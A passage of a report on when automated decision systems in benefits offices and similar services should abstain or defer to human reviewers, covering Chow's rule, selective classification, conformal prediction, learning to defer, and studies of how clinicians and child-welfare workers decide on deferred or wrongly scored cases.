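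Shorter interviews can also reduce waits. Daw and colleagues estimate that 50 extra staff would be enough to keep the wait under two minutes if interviews took half as long. An office that defers cases could likewise save time by sending each case with a list of its blank fields. It should also expect claimants to call about their pending cases, perhaps speaking to the same staff who should be doing the reviews.

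### Does payment continue during the wait?

An office can defer deciding whether a claimant is eligible, but it must still decide whether to pay this week. Interim payment is therefore a forced decision, and the forced cut-off of 0.91 in the benefit example applies to it. Below that cut-off, the office should keep paying until a reviewer has looked at the case.

Suppose the wait is ten weeks. If the office keeps paying, it loses £500 on each ineligible claimant. If it stops paying, each eligible claimant loses £500, which the office counts as £5,000 of harm. Back pay would reduce this harm, but it might come too late for the rent. The table shows how the review band changes. Reviewers make no errors in any row except one, where their error rate is 5%.

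| Arrangement | Continue without review below | Stop without review above |
|---|---|---|
| Forced decision | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Immediate review | 0.15 | 0.985 |
| Immediate review, reviewers wrong 5% of the time | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Ten-week wait, payment continues | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Ten-week wait, payment stops | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Ten-week wait, payment stops only above 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

If payment always stops during a review, the office should keep paying a claimant without a review unless it is already at least 86% sure that the person is ineligible. Freezing payments on weaker suspicion does more harm here than paying without any check.

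The IRS, the US tax authority, holds refunds while it checks returns. It suspended over 13 million returns for further review in the 2025 filing season, which generally delayed the refunds, according to TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*. CPA Practice Advisor's *After ‘Smooth’ 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year* reported that about 3.6 million refunds took longer than the normal processing time that year, with an average wait of seven weeks for electronic filers and 14 for paper filers. In 2026, some taxpayers with frozen returns again waited weeks or months for money they needed for rent, food or medical bills, according to the IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027*.

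California went further with unemployment benefits. Toward the end of 2020, its employment department suspended 1.4 million claims and told 1.1 million people to verify their identity. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports that, as of February 2021, about 409,000 people had done so and 454,000 had never opened the email. The department knew or suspected that 67,000 claims were fraudulent.

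At least 37% of those 1.1 million people could prove who they were. If nearly all of that 37% were genuine, the average probability of fraud in the group was at most about 0.63, which is below 0.91, so at the costs in the example the state should have kept paying while it checked. The real costs were different. Fraud during the pandemic was massive, and if losing a dollar to fraud was as bad as withholding one from a genuine claimant, the cut-off for interim payment would be 0.5. The February figures would then not be enough to decide whether to keep paying, because nobody knew how many of the people who hadn't opened the email were genuine.

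California's Legislative Analyst, the legislature's fiscal adviser, suggested that the department could have told people it had flagged their claims and given them three weeks to verify their identity before it stopped paying, ABC10 reported. The department had also arranged for a bank to freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards, but the California State Auditor found in January 2021 that the department had no plan for unfreezing those that belonged to legitimate claimants.

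### Can an office measure these costs?

Critics of Chow's rule often say that nobody knows the costs. *MOBA* (2019) lists the need for cost information among the shortcomings of existing models. Pietraszek noticed that the chosen cost of a review strongly affected how many cases his classifiers left undecided.

Rough figures are still enough to tell whether many cases should go to a reviewer. In the benefit example with perfect reviewers, halving *F* moves the upper cut-off from 0.985 to 0.97, and doubling it moves the cut-off to 0.9925. Halving *N* moves the lower cut-off from 0.15 to 0.30, and doubling it moves the cut-off to 0.075. So even if *F* and *N* could each be wrong by a factor of two, every claim between 0.30 and 0.97 should go to a reviewer.

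Agencies can also estimate some of the costs, such as the cost of a review, which they can get from payroll records. NSPR (2022) reported the Legislative Analyst's estimate that California denies eligible workers between $500 million and $1 billion in unemployment benefits each year. That range is wide but narrow enough to use in a calculation like the one above.

Deciding how much worse a lost home is than a wasted £1,000 is harder, and data can't settle it. But every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody in the office thought about it. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people object to it.

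A more serious problem is that the agency may count only its own costs. When it wrongly stops a benefit, the claimant bears most of the harm and the agency saves money. If it sets *F* at the £500 it spends on handling an appeal, then under Chow's rule it would stop payment automatically at a score of 0.70, and as many as three in ten of the people it cuts off at that score would be eligible. The rule protects claimants only if somebody makes the agency include their losses.

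### Does deferral let an agency avoid responsibility?

If a deferred case is denied automatically after a deadline, deferring it only delays a forced no. In Missouri, a person was supposed to speak to every applicant, but the state denied those who didn't complete the interview within 30 days, and they accounted for nearly half of all denials. An agency that leaves its hard cases in a queue could also publish a low error rate for the easy ones and say that it hasn't decided against anybody.

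The federal court rejected congestion as an excuse. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, it ruled in May 2024 that the state had denied applicants due process, because they were losing benefits for missing interviews they had no reasonable chance to complete. Daw and colleagues believe this was the first time a court found that an operational system such as a call center violated due process. The choice of whom to defer can also be challenged. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines how abstaining on uncertain cases could amount to indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act.

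Lawsuits are slow, so the default outcome matters more from day to day. A backlog saves the agency money if unresolved cases end in denial, but costs it money if payments continue until someone decides, which gives the agency a reason to clear the backlog. This is harder to arrange for new applicants, who have no payment to continue. The state could pay them provisionally, but might never recover the money from those who turn out to be ineligible.

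Agencies can also shift the work of a deferred case onto the claimant. The Legislative Analyst's office found that California's employment department was flagging legitimate claims and demanding information already in its own databases. If *R* in Chow's rule covered only the official's time, it would leave out the burden that such requests put on claimants. To include that burden, the agency would have to record how long each deferred claimant waited, what information it requested, and how many claimants never replied.

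## How are models trained to abstain or defer?

Chow's rule puts the two cut-offs in the right place only if the office knows how likely each case is to be positive. In practice, the office has past cases and a model whose scores may be wrong. Developers use these to build abstention rules in four main ways. They put a confidence threshold on a model that is already trained, train the abstention rule together with the classifier, use a statistical method called conformal prediction, or train the model on officials' past decisions so that it defers where an official would do better.

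### A confidence threshold on a finished model

If the cutoff between yes and no is a score of 0.5, a model's confidence is the score itself for a yes and one minus the score for a no. A claim scored 0.08 gets a no with a confidence of 0.92. Under the simplest abstention rule, the model abstains on every case below a chosen level of confidence. An office can choose that level by running the model on closed cases whose outcome it has verified and sorting them from most to least confident. The table shows ten invented claims sorted this way.

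| Confidence | Model's answer | Coverage if the model stops here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. An office that accepts an error rate of 15% can let the model decide the seven of ten claims with a confidence of at least 0.74. If the model had been least confident about the three claims it got wrong, it could have decided the other seven without a mistake. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the error rate would be about 30% at every level of coverage. Only the order of the claims matters, so the method can work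 even with badly calibrated scores.

Ten claims are far too few to rely on. Geifman and El-Yaniv published a procedure in 2017 that allows for the size of the sample. The office picks a target error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding the rate that the procedure promises. The procedure tries a threshold in the middle of the sorted list, counts the *n* cases above it and the *e* errors among them, and solves this equation for *b*:

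$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{k}$$

Here *b* is the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors, and *k* is the number of thresholds the search will try. Dividing δ by *k* corrects for testing several thresholds on the same data. If *b* is below the target, the procedure moves to a lower threshold and accepts more cases. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. The error rate on new cases is no higher than the final *b* with probability at least 1 − δ.

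When the model has made no errors, the equation reduces to *b* = 1 − (δ/*k*)^(1/*n*). The model is correct on the four claims in the table where it is most confident, but with δ at 5% the bound on the error rate for such claims is still 67%. With 1,000 closed claims, the office could promise an error rate of at most 1% only if the model answered at least 528 of them without error, or more if it made any errors.

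The procedure's best-known result, from 2017, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of 2%, with 99.9% probability, while a network answered about 59% of the photographs. They counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. When they allowed only one guess, the network could answer about 26% at the same target error rate. Those networks are long out of date, but the procedure works with any classifier because it uses only the order of the cases and the number of errors.

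The guarantee covers the average error rate over the cases the model decides, provided they come from the same population as the sample. It doesn't separate wrongful yeses from wrongful noes. An office can get a separate guarantee for yes answers by running the procedure on those alone, which takes a larger sample.

The target error rate may also be unattainable. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) applied the procedure to a range of selective classifiers. The strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of a model that always gives the most common answer. The best methods had error rates of about a third of that target on average, but the worst had error rates of nearly three times the target. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the bound that the procedure reports. That bound stays above the target when no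 threshold is good enough, so an office has to check it before relying on the target it set.

### Training the abstention rule with the classifier

A developer who adds an abstention threshold after training has trained the model partly on cases it will never decide. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to revising all ten topics for an exam in which students may choose any five questions. A student who revised only the five easiest topics would probably get a better grade.

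Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe earlier work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who proposed in 2016 to learn the classifier *f* and the abstention rule *g* as two separate functions. As before, *g* is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. Each error costs 1 and each abstention costs a fixed amount *c*, so training looks for the pair with the lowest value of

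$$E\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\}\,g(X)+c\,(1-g(X))\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The office has to choose the value of *c*, which plays the same role as the cost of a review in Chow's rule.

SelectiveNet asks for a target coverage *t* instead of a price. It is a neural network with a shared body and three outputs. One output gives the answer, and another gives *g*, which can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. The third output, *h*, has to answer every case. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's settings, the loss is

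$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[R(f,g)+32\,\max(0,\;t-\text{coverage})^2\Big]+\tfrac{1}{2}R(h)$$

*R*(*f*, *g*) is the selective risk, calculated with a smooth measure of error instead of a count of errors. The squared term penalizes the network for abstaining too much. If the target is 80% and the network answers 70% of a batch, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. There is no penalty if it answers 80% or more. *R*(*h*) is the error of the third output over all cases. Without this term, the network would settle on an easy subset before it had learned useful features. Developers discard the third output after training.

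On a standard set of small photographs, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.32% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.42% for a plain threshold on a similar network. On 7,000 answered photographs, that is about 22 errors instead of 29.

Training alone doesn't bring the network to its target coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained one network for 75% coverage, but it answered 80% of the test photographs. They corrected this by moving the threshold on *g* until the target share of a new sample passed. This step needs no verified outcomes, which makes it easier for a public office to carry out. By their formula, 1,000 new claims are enough to bring coverage within about 4 percentage points of the target, with 95% confidence.

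The advantage over simple thresholds did not appear in a larger comparison by Pugnana and colleagues, who tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, 24 of them tabular. Averaging the confidence of several networks and thresholding the result ranked first at every level of coverage, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it at each level. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods at least once. On yes/no tasks, a plain threshold on one network did about as well as the averaged networks. It made 49% as many errors as always giving the most common answer would at 99% coverage, and 36% as many at 70% coverage.

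A plain threshold is therefore a sensible default. It is also easier to run. An office that loses two reviewers can change a threshold in a minute, while SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage. The comparison used only neural networks, and Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that models built from decision trees usually do better on tabular data. This makes the comparison good evidence about abstention methods but weaker evidence about the models a benefits office would probably buy.

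Most of the 18 methods also abstained more often on the rarer class. On seven datasets where that class made up no more than a quarter of the cases, its share of the cases SelectiveNet decided at 70% coverage was only about 38% of its share of all cases. If 21% of all claims were overpaid, only about 8% of the claims that such a model decided would be, so its low error rate would come largely from easy "no" decisions.

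### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers. With two classes, the set can be yes, no, both or neither, and an office can treat "both" as an abstention. The office chooses a rate, such as 90%, and the method guarantees the set contains the correct answer at least that often. Researchers use "coverage" both for this rate and for a different quantity, the share of cases that a model decides, so "capture rate" is a safer name for the first.

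The method first calculates the strangeness of each possible answer, which is one minus the model's probability for that answer. If the model gives a claim a 0.40 probability of being overpaid, "overpaid" has a strangeness of 0.60 and "not overpaid" 0.40. The office then calculates the strangeness of the true answer in each of *n* closed cases and sorts these values from low to high. For a capture rate of 90%, the cut-off is the value in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. The set for a new case contains every answer with a strangeness at or below the cut-off.

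The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is, as long as the new case comes from the same population as the old ones. The new case's true answer is then equally likely to land in any position among the *n* + 1 values, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time.

The cut-off for the thousand invented claims from the start of the report is the 901st value, 0.60. The fourth column below shows the resulting sets.

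| Score | Claims | Overpaid | One cut-off for all claims | A cut-off for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 720 | 36 | no | both |
| 0.40 | 120 | 48 | both | both |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | both | yes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | yes | yes |

With one cut-off, the method abstains on the two middle rows. Its sets contain the true answer for 954 of the 1,000 claims, more than the method guarantees. However, they contain it for 780 of the 790 correct claims (99%) and only 174 of the 210 overpaid ones (83%). This gap is possible because the guarantee applies only to the average over all claims, and most claims are correct.

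The guarantee is even less informative about a particular person. If 1% of claimants have a foreign pension, the sets could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 90% of claimants overall. To promise 90% for one claimant, the office would need many closed cases just like theirs.

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian, sorts the overpaid and the correct claims into separate lists and takes a cut-off from each. The resulting sets are guaranteed to contain the correct label for 90% of the claims in each class. Here the cut-offs are 0.95 for "overpaid" and 0.40 for "not overpaid", and the last column of the table shows the result. The 36 overpaid claims scored 0.05 have the same score as 684 correct ones, so the method can cover 90% of overpaid claims only by putting "overpaid" into all 720 sets. The office would have to review 840 claims instead of 180. With more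 finely graded scores the increase would be smaller, but it would have the same cause.

A plain yes from this method can also be wrong. Of the 160 claims in the bottom two rows, 34 are correct, the same number that the forced classifier wrongly flagged. The guarantee covers how many overpaid claims have "overpaid" in their set, but not how many of the people who get a yes owe money. An office that stops payments needs to know the second figure.

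In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) measured the same trade-off on 15 real datasets, including credit, fraud and hospital records, with seven kinds of model. At a promised rate of 90%, a single cut-off captured on average only 30.5% of the rarer class. On records of faults in truck air-pressure systems, some models captured less than 1%. Separate cut-offs raised the average to 92.2% but also raised the share of cases deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%.

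The July 2026 study also assigned penalties of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a missed positive and 0.5 to a review. A penalty-based version of the class-conditional method averaged 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for forced decisions at the best threshold. It kept this advantage as long as reviewers were wrong on fewer than 18% of the cases they received.

These cost figures are much less reliable than the capture rates. The main table lists the cost of forced decisions as 0.340, not 0.510. It also lists a total cost of 0.021 per case for the cost-based method, which defers 72% of cases. At 0.5 per review, the reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, so that total is possible only if reviews are almost free. Singh and colleagues also report that a review could be worth up to 4.35 if a missed positive cost 50. By Chow's rule, even a perfect review is worth less than 1 at those costs when the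 scores are accurate, so either the forced decisions used very poor scores or the figure is wrong.

Singh and colleagues also send "neither" results to a reviewer, treating them as a sign of an unusual case. But with two classes and this measure of strangeness, a set is empty only when the score lies in a middle range and the cut-offs are strict, so an unfamiliar file that scores 0.99 gets a plain yes. In effect, the method puts two cut-offs on the same score that Chow's rule uses, but chooses them to meet a capture rate instead of to minimize expected loss.

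Separate cut-offs need enough cases of the rarer class. With fewer than nine verified overpayments, the method must include "overpaid" in every set at a 90% rate. Singh and colleagues recommend other techniques when there are fewer than 50.

### Learning to defer

The three methods so far ignore who receives the deferred cases. Learning to defer adds that person to the loss. Mozannar and Sontag credit the set-up to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), but object that their approach doesn't let the model adapt to the expert. If *M* is the official's decision, the joint loss is

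$$L(f,g)=E\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\}\,g(X)+\mathbf{1}\{M\neq Y\}\,(1-g(X))\big]$$

This loss replaces the fixed penalty *c* in the 2016 loss with the official's errors. The best possible rule defers a case when the official is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If officials are right on 80% of claims of every kind, the model should defer a claim scored 0.60 and decide one scored 0.90. An office can also add the cost of the official's time to the loss.

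Developers can't train a network on this loss directly. Training works by nudging the model's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a count of errors doesn't respond to nudges. It stays the same until some case flips from wrong to right, and then it jumps. Developers therefore use a surrogate, a smooth loss whose lowest point leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as a third class beside yes and no. The model gives the three options probabilities that sum to one, and the loss for each past case is

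$$-\log p_{Y}(X)\;-\;\mathbf{1}\{M=Y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(X)$$

The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the correct answer. The second falls as the model puts more probability on deferring, but it applies only to cases the official got right. For the claim scored 0.60 and an official who is right 80% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model puts 33% on yes, 22% on no and 44% on defer, so the model defers. For the claim scored 0.90, the best values are 50%, 6% and 44%, so the model answers yes.

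Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing this loss always gives the ideal rule, a property called consistency. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent any function. For simpler models, it matters that the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together. Suppose officials are excellent at judging employees' claims but poor at judging those of the self-employed. A simple classifier trained to fit both kinds may do badly on both. Joint training can leave employees' claims to officials and fit the classifier to the claims of the self-employed.

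The loss contains both *M* and *Y*, so every training case needs an official's decision and a separately verified outcome. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give the example of chest X-rays, where *Y* might be the consensus of three or more radiologists and *M* the opinion of another one. Administrative records often hold only the caseworker's decision. If the office also uses that decision as *Y*, the caseworker appears to make no errors, and the model learns to defer every case.

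Even with good data, finding the best classifier and deferral rule can be hard. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which each draws one straight boundary through the data. They proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error rate clearly below one half, even when some pair makes no errors. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect straight boundary whenever one exists.

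In the proof, the official always says no. The model and the official can then reach zero errors only if the positive cases are those on the right side of both boundaries, and earlier work had shown that finding two such boundaries is hard. The theorem concerns the worst possible data and applies only to algorithms that must return two straight boundaries. On moderately sized problems, Mozannar and colleagues found the best possible pair with a commercial optimization program, which can also cap the share of cases deferred.

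Collecting officials' decisions is the main expense. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) reduces it by choosing which cases to show to the human expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) covers several experts. For each past case, its algorithm picks one expert at random and asks for that expert's answer with a probability that depends on how much the deferral rules still under consideration disagree. An office with three officials and 10,000 closed claims would need at most 10,000 opinions instead of 30,000. In experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the usual queries. It assumes that the true outcomes are already known, and it saves work during training but does not limit how many cases officials receive afterwards.

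In newer work, the system also chooses what information to get for the expert. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system picks an expert and a source of advice together, before it has seen the advice. It takes the pair with the lowest sum of expected error, expert's fee and source's fee. Suppose an official is wrong on 20% of some kind of claim, but only 5% with a payslip in hand. If an error counts as 1 and the fee for fetching a payslip is 0.10, the payslip brings the sum to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, compared with 0.20 without it, so the office should ask for it.

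The gains so far are small. On a fraud detection task, the method's average loss was 0.253, compared with 0.258 for a more standard way of training a model to make the same choice. The three "experts" in that test were other models, so the test gives no evidence about officials.

### One incomplete file under each method

In the invented claim where the employer never replied, the software coded the blank as 0 and the claim scored 0.08. That is a confidence of 0.92, so a threshold of 0.90 lets the model decide the claim. If blanks are as common in new claims as they were in the sample, Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds, but only on average across the claims the model decides. Suppose the model decides 900 complete files with an error rate of 0.5% and 100 incomplete ones with an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is 1.45%, which meets a 2% target. The office can hold incomplete files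 to the target too by running the procedure on them separately.

Unlike a threshold on the score, an abstention rule trained jointly with the classifier can learn to abstain whenever the employer's figure is missing, even if the score is close to 0 or 1. It can learn this only if the developers gave it a "missing" flag and the training data included cases where the figure was missing and the classifier was wrong.

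A single conformal cut-off of 0.60 gives the claim a no. Separate cut-offs for each class give it "both", but they would do the same for a claim with the same score and a complete file, so the blank makes no difference. Separate cut-offs for complete and incomplete files would help more. They are also easier to use, because an office can see whether a file is complete before it knows whether the claim is overpaid.

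In learning to defer, whether the model passes files with blanks to officials depends on how officials handled them in the past. If officials used to phone the employer, their decisions on such files will have been accurate, and the model will learn to defer to them. The advantage disappears if the office later tells officials to decide from the file alone. A system that chooses a source of advice as well as an expert comes closest to what these files need, because it can request the employer's reply.

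### What goes wrong after launch

Raising the confidence threshold can increase the error rate among the decided cases. In the table of ten claims, raising it from 0.74 to 0.88 increases the error rate from 14% to 20%, because the model was right on both of the claims it no longer decides. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold never increases the error rate if, and only if, the model's decisions in any band of confidence are no more accurate on average than its decisions above that band. An office can check this condition by sorting recent closed cases into bands.

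Doku regards the theorem as straightforward and puts more weight on why the condition fails. Confidence can be low because the system has too little data about a person or because circumstances have changed. Doku tested both causes with a system that predicts film ratings and uses the number of past ratings as its measure of confidence. For people new to the system, the typical error fell from 1.057 stars to 1.012 as the system declined up to a quarter of its predictions. When Doku trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, the error first fell from 1.027 to 1.021. It then rose to 1.035, which was worse than never abstaining, by the time the system declined a quarter of its predictions.

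A benefits office could face the second problem after a change in the rules. It may hold thousands of past claims from people in a given situation, so a confidence measure based on that number would be high even though the claims reflect the old rules. Disagreement among five models was a better signal in Doku's test, where it reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small reversal. The test used film ratings, so the figures themselves don't carry over to benefits. The good result for missing data also came from a measure that counted the data directly, and a score computed from filled-in blanks doesn't do that.

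A change in the population also undermines the formal guarantees, because both Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure and conformal prediction assume that new cases resemble the sample. Suppose a new kind of casual work raises the share of overpayments among the invented claims scored 0.05 from 5% to 10%. Errors among the 820 claims that the model decides rise from 46 to 82, and selective risk rises from 5.6% to 10%. The model still defers the same 180 claims, so the office can't detect the extra errors from its workload.

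Abstention methods can fail to reject even inputs that differ extremely from the training data. Pugnana and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures of random noise, which a good abstention rule should always decline. No method declined all of the noise on every dataset. At a target coverage of 70%, the averaged networks that had ranked first on ordinary images still classified about 22% of the noise.

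Poor calibration affects each method differently. A plain threshold needs only scores that rank cases in the right order. Conformal prediction still captures the true answer at the chosen rate whatever the scores, although bad scores lead to more deferrals. Learning to defer is more vulnerable because it compares the model's estimated chance of being right with the official's. If the model's estimate is 90% but the true figure is 75%, the system will leave cases with the model even when an official would have got 80% of them right.

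All four methods also need verified outcomes, which an office usually has for only some of its decisions. If it investigates only the claims that the model flags, it will find the 34 wrongful flags in the invented example but none of the 84 overpayments that the model missed. If it then tunes a threshold on those results, it will be counting every no as correct. Appeals don't make up for the missing outcomes, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. With learning to defer, officials also see only the deferred cases once the system is running, so the office stops learning how well they would decide the rest.

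The remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random. Of 10,000 claims like the invented ones, the model would leave 8,400 unflagged. An office that checked 2% of those would look at 168 claims and find about 17 overpayments. Counting each overpayment 50 times, since the office checked one claim in 50, gives an estimate of 850, close to the true figure of 840. DeSalvo et al. and Montreuil et al. use the same weighting for opinions and advice that they collect on only some cases. About 151 of the 168 people checked would have been paid correctly, so the office should keep payments going during the checks.

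## Do people decide well on the cases a model passes to them?

Learning to defer uses officials' past decisions to predict how they will decide the cases that a model passes to them. Similarly, in most evaluations of selective prediction, researchers collect people's decisions on every case, made without a model, and combine the model's decisions on the cases it would keep with people's decisions on the rest. The combined figure is right only if people who know that the model abstained decide as they would without a model. If they don't, the office has the wrong estimate of its reviewers' error rate, and therefore the wrong review band.

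### Clinicians who knew that the model had abstained

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The 45 cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these conditions or none, so the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids in each case.

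Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without a model. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. Of the clinicians, 125 chosen at random saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead them. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition. The table covers only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

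| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment withheld) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall in accuracy from 62% to 50% is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a model's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Hiding the wrong predictions returned false positives to their level without a model but did not reduce false negatives. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the model deferred. An evaluation that used the clinicians' unaided decisions for the deferred cases would not have counted those 11 extra misses. The difference in false negatives was statistically significant, but the difference between 62% and 55% accuracy was not.

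Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the model had found nothing, despite the check at the start. Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily, so a clinician who saw a high score for heart failure thought less about pneumonia. The experiment can't separate the two. The false negative rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

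Everyone did the cases without a model first, so tiredness could also account for some of the later misses. It probably doesn't account for all of them, because the experienced clinicians answered in the same order and their miss rate hardly changed.

Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so no real system could abstain as well as theirs did. This let them study how people react to a deferral without the mistakes that an abstention rule would add. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and the model's average accuracy on those 28 was 10%. A real rule can use only the model's confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide many right ones. If it hid half of the wrong predictions, these figures suggest that clinicians would decide about 52% or 53% of those conditions correctly, instead of 55%.

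### The wording of a deferral

Telling people about a deferral can also improve their decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred, and each photograph came with one of four messages. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's best guess was right on half of them.

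| Message with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures are derived from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. They think that telling people the model had deferred made them expect a hard photograph and concentrate, although they didn't measure how long anyone took. Showing people the model's prediction did harm because they relied on it most when they were unsure. It raised their accuracy by 5 points where the model was right and lowered it by almost 9 where the model was wrong. People mostly agreed with the model already where it was right, so seeing its prediction could help only a little.

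A reviewer's usual accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Volunteers who had labelled the whole photograph collection were right about 96% of the time, while the participants were right on about 60% of the deferred photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The two groups were different people and the set was unusually balanced, so the size of the drop is only approximate. Participants who saw no prediction worked from the same photographs as the model, and on the ones it got wrong they did no better than chance.

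Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other data or for people with other levels of expertise, and the clinicians' false negatives support this doubt. One difference is that the photograph task had a single question, which the model either answered or didn't, while in the hospital cases the model answered some questions and deferred others. A benefits model that checks earnings, savings and household members separately would more closely resemble the hospital cases. If it flags a claimant's savings and defers on earnings, the official may focus on the savings and barely look at the earnings. An office could try asking officials to record a view on the deferred item before they see the other results, though neither experiment tested this.

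### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Most evidence from public services comes from models that advise on every case, but it still shows whether officials notice when a model is wrong. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scores calls to its child welfare hotline from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public agencies. A call worker then decides whether to send an investigator. If the tool scored the predicted risk of a child being removed from home at 18 or more, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

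The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. This is the same mistake as coding an employer's missing reply as 0, and nothing on the screen showed the error. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

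Workers investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label and overrode the label on the rest. When the correct score would not have triggered the label, they overrode it 43% of the time. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have carried the label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

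A correct score is only a prediction, so a worker who agrees with it may still be wrong about the child. The investigators' findings are a partial check. In the same 11-to-15 group, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They also had time to look, and they knew how to read the raw records because they had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these reasons partly from conversations with county staff and could not test each one separately. The researchers ask whether people hired after the county adopted the tool would do as well.

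### A field experiment in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomized experiment with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. It covered 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, heard each allegation read out, looked up the family's history and agreed on whether to investigate. For a random set of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it.

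Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, a fall of about 0.03 from 0.17 per child. The p-value was 0.068, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, though most other methods gave similar results. The experiment found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals from home, but it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals. These results are encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the tool protected children.

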